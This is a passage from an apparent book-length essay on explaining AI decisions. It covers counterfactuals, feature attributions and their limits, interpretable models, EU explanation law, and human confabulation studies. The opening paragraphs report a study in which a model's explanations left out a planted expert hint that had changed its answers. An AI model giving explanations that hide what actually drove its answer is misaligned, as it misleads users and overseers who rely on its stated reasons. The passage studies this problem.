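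Two accounts fit these transcripts equally well. When generating the explanation, the system may not have used the expert's sentence at all, and may have made up a reason from the question and the chosen option. Or it may have used the sentence, for instance to find support for the expert's choice, without mentioning it. Both would produce the same words, so collecting more transcripts would not show which account is correct.

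In ordinary use, the reader has even less to go on than Eftekharizadeh, who had run every question with and without the expert's sentence and so knew that it had changed the answers. Someone with a single transcript that doesn't mention the expert cannot tell whether the model ignored the sentence or followed it. Even if the transcript does mention the expert, the reader cannot be sure that the sentence affected the answer, since a model can refer to a hint that made no difference.

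Looking inside the model can also mislead. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that closely tracked which option the expert had named. Altering the activations along that pattern affected the explanation more than a random change did, which seemed to show that the explanation used the expert's sentence. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure after scrambling the records of which option the expert had named, so that the resulting pattern could carry no information about it. Altering the activations along the scrambled pattern still produced 61 to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore came from a general disturbance of the model, and it remains unknown whether the explanation used the expert's sentence at all.

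## The view that an explanation says what would have changed the answer

Eftekharizadeh ran every question with and without the expert's sentence and found that the sentence had changed his models' answers. He did not need to trace the computation or trust the models' own accounts. Some philosophers and lawyers think this kind of knowledge is most of what people want when they ask why a system answered as it did. A person who has been refused a loan wants to know which facts would have had to be different for the application to succeed, and anyone who can rerun the system on altered facts can find out.

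### Why this and not that

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question is incomplete until we know what the asker is contrasting the fact with. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it and didn't throw it away. Each contrast needs a different answer. A patient who asks why a mole was labelled "malignant" and not "benign" has supplied the contrast, and an answer that ignores it may be true without answering the patient's question.

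In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. His best-known example is paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis that only a minority of sufferers develop. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, and only Jones had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Jones fell ill rather than Smith, even though Jones was unlikely to develop paresis. If both men had syphilis, it doesn't explain the difference. Similarly, a low income cannot explain why a bank turned down one applicant and accepted another who earned just as little.

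James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) treats a cause as something that would make a difference to the effect if someone changed it without disturbing any other route to the effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand does not bring rain. An explanation should therefore let people work out what would have happened if things had been different.

A researcher can test directly what would have changed a network's answer by altering one number on a loan application, keeping the rest fixed and running the network again. The result concerns only what the network would do, so entering a higher income shows whether the score would rise, not whether richer people repay their loans. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn.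 It may be true that a different birthday would have changed that judgment, whether or not star signs have anything to do with trustworthiness.

Even a simple event has countless causes in Woodward's sense, and people mention very few of them. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people choose. People tend to pick causes that are unusual or that somebody chose, so they blame a house fire on the dropped cigarette rather than the oxygen in the room. They also explain things in conversation and leave out what the listener already knows. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter conclude from this research that an answer to a why-question about a machine should say why the machine did one thing rather than another, select a few causes and leave room for a reply. They add that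 Miller and colleagues had checked a reading list of papers on explainable AI and found none that used the social sciences' work on explanation.

American law usually requires a similar kind of explanation from people. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), from a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, found that the law varies a good deal in when it requires an explanation but is fairly consistent about what the explanation must contain. A person usually has to show whether and how certain facts affected the decision. They can do this by listing the main factors, by showing whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, or by showing why two similar cases ended differently. Doshi-Velez and Kortz thought that engineers could generally build AI systems to meet this standard, though sometimes at considerable cost.

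### The smallest change that gets the loan

Wachter and colleagues propose giving people counterfactual explanations. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have approved it if their income had been £45,000. Such an explanation gives the values of some variables and the other values that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. It describes how the decision depends on facts outside the system, so people don't need to understand the millions of numbers inside.

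Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to five times their years in their current job, and lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and two years in the job scores 40 + 10 = 50, so the lender turns them down.

| What changes | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 2 | 50 | Fail |
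| Higher income | 50 | 2 | 60 | Pass |
| Longer in the job | 40 | 4 | 60 | Pass |
| Some of each | 45 | 3 | 60 | Pass |
| Better-paid job elsewhere | 52 | 0 | 52 | Fail |

The lender could say that the applicant failed because their income was below 50, or because they had spent less than four years in the job. Both statements are correct, and neither is more fundamental.

Ideally, according to Wachter and colleagues, the explanation would describe the "closest possible world" in which the applicant passes, meaning the one that differs least from the actual world. But a £10,000 change in income can't be compared with a two-year change in time in the job until someone chooses a common scale. One option is to divide each change by the amount that applicants typically differ. If incomes typically differ by £20,000 and time in the job by two years, the income change is half a typical difference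 and the change in years is a whole one, so the income change is smaller. If incomes differ by £5,000 and time in the job by eight years, the change in years is smaller. Wachter and colleagues admit that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They often prefer to give people several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change.

The last row of the table shows how advice based on a true counterfactual can go wrong. Suppose an applicant hears that an income of 50 would have been enough and moves to an employer who pays 52. The applicant loses the two years built up in the old job and fails again, because the counterfactual was based on time in the job staying the same. Wachter and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest calculating the effect of a change in income together with the career change that would produce it.

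They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. The table works well for getting a better result. It also helps with contesting the decision, since an applicant who really earns 50 can show that the lender has the wrong figure. It helps less with understanding. Suppose the lender had instead used a rule that accepts anyone with an income of 50 or four years in the job. Our applicant would get the same two explanations. Yet someone with an income of 45 and three years in the job passes under the formula and fails under the rule. As with Networks A and B, two systems can match in everything the asker has seen and still work differently.

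This lack of detail makes counterfactuals attractive to companies, because a few of them reveal little about a trade secret. It also lets a company choose which counterfactuals to disclose. If a different postcode would have got the applicant the loan as surely as a higher income, the lender can mention only the income without saying anything false. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that we have more reason to suspect a decision when the decision-maker had access to a forbidden fact, such as race, or to a proxy for it. If the applicant or a regulator can choose which input to change, they can find out whether the postcode mattered on its own by changing only that and running the system again.

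Counterfactuals work less well for photographs. A loan application has a few entries that a person understands, while a picture has perhaps a million pixels, and researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes spread over many pixels can make a network give a different label. The closest photograph that the network calls "benign" may look identical to the one it calls "malignant". That is an alarming fact about the network, but a dermatologist can't learn from it whether the lesion's ragged border mattered. A useful counterfactual has to change something a person can recognise, even though a smaller change would also alter the label.

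### Dividing a score among the facts

Many tools instead score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. This set of scores is called a feature attribution. The best-known method is based on a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted the rule to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

Suppose a system gives a score of 10 when it has neither fact A nor fact B, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 70 with both. A adds 20 points if it comes before B and 50 if it comes after, so its share of the final score depends on the order. Shapley's rule averages what each fact adds over every possible order.

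| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B, then A | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The two averages add up to 60, the difference between having both facts and having neither. This property, called completeness, is a large part of the method's appeal. A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10. The remaining 30 appears only when both are present, and the rule treats the facts evenly by giving each half of it.

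Removing fact A lowers the applicant's score from 70 to 20, a loss of 50 rather than 35, and removing fact B lowers it by 40. Neither the 35 assigned to A nor the 25 assigned to B is the result of any single change. They are fair shares by a reasonable definition of fairness, but they are of no direct use to a person who wants to know what to do next.

The number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Twenty facts have 2^20, or 1,048,576, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

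A harder problem lies in the words "with neither fact". A network that expects an income and a number of years cannot run on an empty form, so someone has to decide what goes in the blank spaces. In the lender's formula, the share of each fact is simply its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the value used to fill the blank. The applicant with an income of 40 and two years in the job then gets a different explanation for each choice of filling:

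| Values used for "no information" | Score with those values | Share of income | Share of years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 0, no years | 0 | +40 | +10 |
| An average applicant: income 45, six years | 75 | −5 | −20 |
| A typical recent success: income 50, four years | 70 | −10 | −10 |

In the first row, income is the applicant's great strength. In the second, the short time in the job is the main reason for failing, and in the third, both facts count equally against the applicant. The arithmetic is right in all three rows, but each gives the answer to a different contrastive question, of the kind van Fraassen described: why the applicant scored 50 rather than nothing, rather than the average, or rather than a score like that of someone who got the loan. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the applicant is being compared with, and software often chooses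 the comparison without drawing attention to it.

Programs commonly fill the blanks with values from many real applicants and average the results. If they draw each value separately, they can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the network's response to such people may be meaningless. They can avoid this by drawing only from applicants who resemble the person in the facts already filled in, but then a fact that the system never uses can receive credit. For example, a system's score might equal the applicant's income. Suppose half the applicants earn 40 and have short careers, and the other half earn 60 and have long ones. For an applicant who earns 60, the expected score is 50 when neither fact is known. It is 60 when either fact is known, because everyone with a long career earns 60. Shapley's rule then gives each fact 5 points, even though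 the system never uses career length.

Other tools fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case and give each fact one weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from Miller to show the limits of a single weight. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If they hear that it has three wings, they will assume it lost one, but if they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly, so the effect of a change depends on its size. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so that judgement depends on the combination of legs and wings, not on either alone.

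Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simple models to Newton's physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newton's physics fails, but a person who receives a simplified model of a lender's system usually doesn't know that model's limits and may apply it to a case where it is wrong. Someone who does know the limits can get more than one explanation from the model, because it can answer many "what if" questions. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats simplified models as tools that people can use to derive explanations, and thinks calling the tools themselves explanations is confusing.

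### Maps that stayed the same when the network changed

Attribution methods for photographs usually produce a map that highlights the pixels that mattered. The simplest version measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These maps are often noisy, so researchers devised variants that look cleaner. For example, guided backpropagation discards the negative values at each layer as it works back from the label to the pixels, and tends to give a crisp outline of the object.

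In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that shows what the network relies on should change. The plain maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers, and they still outlined the bird or the dog. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise individual examples. Some methods again produced maps much like those of a properly trained network. The crisp maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without being trained to recognise anything.

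Such maps are persuasive because an outline of a bird next to the label "bird" looks like the right reason. The check is an old result by this field's standards, and the plain maps passed it. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the failures were due to the tasks and not the methods. This may vindicate some of the maps, but the check still showed that a map can highlight sensible things without reflecting the network.

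Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some limits apply however carefully one chooses the tasks. Their theorems cover methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Both SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for images, meet these conditions. They proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who relies on such an attribution may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a change in a fact.

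A system that uses only one fact shows how this can happen. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone, and both give a score of 10 at an income of zero and 50 at an income of 40. The first lender's score keeps rising beyond 40, while the second's peaks at 40 and then falls, perhaps because the loan is meant for people on modest incomes. A complete method has to credit income with 50 − 10 = 40 points in both cases. For an applicant at 40, earning slightly more would raise the first lender's score and lower the second's, but the attribution is the same.

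Despite the theorems, attributions sometimes point the right way, as they do in a simple formula like the first lender's, but nobody can tell from an attribution whether it does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which they found can do better than more elaborate methods. For the two lenders, that means trying an income of 41.

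Günther and colleagues extended the criticism to counterfactuals in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. If we assume only that the model's output varies smoothly with its input, a counterfactual for a single case is not informative in their sense, and neither is a list of how sensitive the output is to each fact. The lender who might have used a formula or a rule is a simple example of this problem. The problem matters little to an applicant who only wants their own loan, because the counterfactual they received is still true. But an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everyone will need many test cases or some knowledge of how simple the model is.

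### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts, hospitals and lenders should make important decisions with models that people can read directly, rather than with black boxes that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, one could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know which cases those are.

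Her main example comes from criminal justice. Courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues used a program to search for short lists of rules that predict new arrests. One list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

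A defendant can see from this list what would have changed the prediction and can check whether the court has their age and record right. They can also object to the rules, since many people would think it unfair to count a man's sex against him. A readable list can still be unfair, but it lets people debate its fairness openly.

Readable models can also reveal mistakes that test results hide. In the 1990s, researchers predicting which pneumonia patients would die found that a program trained on hospital records had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The records showed this because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, and others they couldn't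 see. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus terms for a few pairs of facts. The asthma effect was visible, and a doctor could remove it. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tested.

Critics reply that such results depend on the kind of data. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of facts that already mean something to people, such as ages, incomes and blood pressures, and the evidence there mostly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven models of the kind that Caruana used with seven common alternatives on 20 sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Rudin also expects this on general grounds, because when many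 different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. But a simple model is not guaranteed to exist, and if one does, someone still has to find it.

For photographs, sound and text, the individual input numbers mean nothing to a person, and no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a large network. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify a label by matching parts of a picture to parts of training pictures. For example, a network might identify a bird's species by matching its head to one in a training picture. The group reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. However, the networks still measure similarity using learned features, so a person can see which two patches were matched but not always what they have in common. Nobody has a readable replacement for o3 or for a language model that drafts a medical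 opinion. Rudin's advice thus seems sound for the lender and the court, where black boxes often add little accuracy, but it offers little help with the systems that prompted the question.

Other critics point out that a model with a simple form can still be hard to follow when it has hundreds of terms. Experiments with users would have to show whether people actually understand readable models better.

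### What European law accepts

Courts do not always need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the example of American product liability, where a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the company chose the design. The European Union has taken a different approach to automated decisions about people, though its lawyers disagreed for years about how much that approach required. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals partly as explanations companies could give without being legally required to.

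The dispute reached the EU's highest court through a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the documents, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. Yet the information it sent her seemed to show that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

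In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A company cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its system is complicated.

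The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the court in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier, but the ruling still requires more than a single helpful counterfactual. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A lender that used both income and postcode but mentioned only income would probably not meet this requirement.

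The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that only sounds reasonable. The judges said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the favourable result it had sent to CK differed from the one that had lost her the contract. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person asking may see. The judges ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In principle, an authority with this access could also rerun the system to check a stated counterfactual, which would be much easier than checking an account of the system's inner workings.

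The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a credit agency might argue that it only supplies a score and that the operator makes the decision. The same court had already largely ruled out this argument in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the score itself counts as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

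The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with a machine's help. Its Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is less specific than the Court's ruling about how the system used a person's data. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR's right overshadows it.

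The right in Article 86 of the AI Act formally already applies, but its starting date has become confusing. In 2025, the Austrian social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed much of it, moving the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which follows the amended text, places the article in Chapter IX, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands.

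In practice, people may have to wait longer to use this right. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) makes clear that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system officially has that status until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. On a plain reading, this exemption extends to Article 86, though no court has yet said so. Someone denied a loan by a scoring system today would do better to rely on CK's case.

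## The view that a tested record is enough

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an opaque machine if careful tests have shown it to be accurate. He compared such machines to lithium, which doctors have used to steady mood for half a century, although why it works is still uncertain. A psychiatrist could not explain lithium to a patient in the way that a credit agency in the European Union must now explain how its software judged an applicant.

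### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London thinks the demand for explanation comes from an ideal of expertise that suits structural engineering. An engineer knows how loads and materials behave, can calculate what a bridge will bear, and can tell a town council which parts of the design are negotiable. Doctors know far less about causes. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. Aristotle noticed that healers with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only the theory.

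Trusting a theory too much has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because the theory then was that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because these people developed the disease more often than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

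Doctors' decisions about individual patients are often opaque too. The patient in the clinic is usually older or sicker than the people in the trials, so the doctor adjusts the treatment, relying on associations that she may not be able to spell out. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay, argues that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at such predictions and undervalue statistical methods. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. (The dilemma arises only where the readable model really is less accurate, and Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so.)

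London wants regulators to treat a diagnostic system much as they treat a drug, approving it for specific uses and discouraging others. He does not consider a high test score enough. The system's makers would have to test it on data from several settings, look for the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the decision. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy in use.

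Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Against Interpretability*, which Pedeferri (2021) has summarised under the same title. She complains that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say when an engineer has achieved it. She also thinks people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as ensuring that a system's answers are justified or that it does not discriminate, and then mistake this one possible solution for the problem itself.

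There are more direct ways to achieve some of these aims. An auditor who suspects a lender's system of discriminating against women can compare its decisions on men and women with similar finances, without knowing anything about its parameters. But a good record would not have helped CK or the Go professionals. A direct test also detects only the problems that someone has thought to look for. An auditor who checks for sex discrimination, for example, will not find out that the system marks people down for their first names.

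### Where a good record misleads

Outside mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, a record covers only the cases that someone has tried. A program that is wrong in 1% of cases would get through 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). After 300 correct answers in a row, a hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the program's error rate is below 1%, but only if the next patients come from the same population as the 300. The record is also weak evidence about small groups, since a condition that affects one patient in a hundred will have turned up about three times.

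The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is the best-known case against relying on a tested record. According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural network of the 1990s scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An ordinary statistical model scored 0.77. The test and training patients came from the same records, so if the network had learned the dangerous rule that asthma patients are low-risk, the rule would have improved its score. More testing of the same kind would only have made the researchers more confident in the network.

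London thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from this case. A model that predicts a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients under standard care is right, because their standard care includes intensive care. It could even help a hospital find other patients who need more attention than they usually get. But using it to decide whom to send home would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that decision. With better data on who received which treatment, even a simple program would learn that asthma without intensive care is dangerous.

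This is a fair diagnosis of the error, but it doesn't explain how a hospital would notice the error in time. A prospective trial of the kind London recommends might have revealed the danger, though possibly through the deaths of asthmatic patients whom the program had sent home. Reading the rule another program had learned was much safer. Caruana's readable model later showed something nobody had been looking for, that a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason.

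In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, where about 1% did. The network scored 0.931 on the measure described above when tested on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

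The researchers found that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from almost without error. One clue is the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture, which differ between hospitals. Knowing the hospital is very useful for predicting pneumonia when one hospital has so many more cases than the other. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every New York patient above every Maryland patient would have scored 0.861. Within any single hospital, the same method would score 0.5, no better than guessing. When Zech and colleagues increased the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, the network did better on images from those hospitals but no better on images from Indiana.

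The same pattern appeared during the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021) that networks which seemed to recognise COVID-19 in X-rays failed at new hospitals. The networks had relied partly on features such as the lettering at the edge of the image.

Testing at another hospital exposed the problem in both X-ray cases, and London asks for exactly this kind of test, so the cases count against narrow records more than against records in general. But a tester who chooses the next hospital has to guess which differences might matter, and there are always more differences than hospitals in which to test them. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine partly because it can prevent people from making sure that a model will work in new settings. To know whether a record covers the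 next case, people need to know something about how the system works or how it was developed.

### The recipe and the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, recommend the second kind of knowledge. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can produce an image-recognising network, and that anyone who takes a course can learn to understand them. The code specifies the architecture (how the units connect), the goal (a formula that measures error) and the learning rule (how training adjusts the parameters). The trained network contains millions of parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how it works.

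Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this difference will last, because some skills cannot be described briefly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10^48 possible games, and a principle that ruled out half of them would lower that 49-digit exponent by only about 0.3. People have tried for centuries to condense Go into books, without great success. Recognising objects is similar, because it depends on many particular facts that follow from no general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that recognises objects has to store such facts. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters,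 which is still too many for anyone to read.

They therefore divide the explanation of a network into a short list of principles that can be taught and a mass of data that can only be referred to. This advice is mainly for neuroscientists, who they think should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

This explanation helps answer the hospital buyer's question about how the mole-labelling network learned. It also helps people predict mistakes. A radiologist who hears that the pneumonia network was trained on data from one hospital with many cases and another with very few can guess what it may have learned, and which new hospital to test it on. An engineer can see from the training recipe what to change, whereas the finished network alone, as Lillicrap and Kording remark, is of little use beyond the task it already performs.

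The training recipe does not explain to a patient why the label was "malignant" this time. Lillicrap and Kording concede that, beyond pointing at the parameters, we cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog or chooses one Go move over another. The recipe also does not determine which network results, since, as London notes, different starting values can produce different models from the same data. Outsiders usually don't know what data a commercial system was trained on.

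Their pessimism about anything in between now looks slightly excessive. They said that a real description of a trained network would let a programmer write the network's code directly, without training. Nanda's account of the modulo-113 network meets this standard, since its three formulas are easy to program. The circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku fall far short of it for the whole model, but they show something true about how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Nobody could have offered that much for a commercial language model in 2019.

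### People who give false reasons

London's comparison with doctors depends on people being poor at explaining their own judgements. Psychologists have tested this in much the same way as researchers later tested language models with planted hints.

The classic collection of such tests is by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. All four were identical, but people strongly favoured the ones on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned the position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The same article notes that a later attempt to repeat the result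 had mixed success.)

Because the stockings were identical, there may have been no good reason to report. Another experiment avoids this difficulty. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, then name examples of various things. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

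When asked specifically, about a third did say that the pairs had probably affected them. Across the eight cues, the number of people who reported an effect ranged from 0% to 244% of the number Nisbett and Wilson estimated the cue had really influenced. So for at least one cue, nobody reported a real effect, and for another, more than twice as many people reported an effect as had probably experienced one.

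Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, which is also how they explain strangers' choices. In a third experiment that supports this, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies lacked a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same thing. Reading the passage apparently taught students no more about its effect on them than they could have guessed by imagining it.

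Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, but were bad at finding them. Their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. On their theory, people should be right about their reasons whenever the real cause is noticeable and seems a likely one.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. Their 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the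 figure was no more than 26%.

The reasons people gave for the switched photographs were as detailed and as confident as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got a similar result with jam and tea. Their participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

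Recent work has made these results harder to interpret. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from researchers in Tübingen, reports that participants' pupils widened on all the switched trials, including those on which they said nothing. This suggests that people register the switch but hesitate to mention it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* also describes people who missed switches after being told to look for them.

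Which side is right may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe a stated reason. If the participants did notice at some level, then they explained a choice they suspected was not theirs, out of politeness or doubt, and this doesn't make their explanations any more reliable.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for human self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's stated weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated weights rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones. The average correlation was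 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. Another group, paid for accuracy, saw all of someone else's choices and tried to guess the weights, but did worse than the people who had made the choices. This is some evidence that people explaining their own choices do more than guess as an outsider would, although they were much less accurate about how they had combined the weights.

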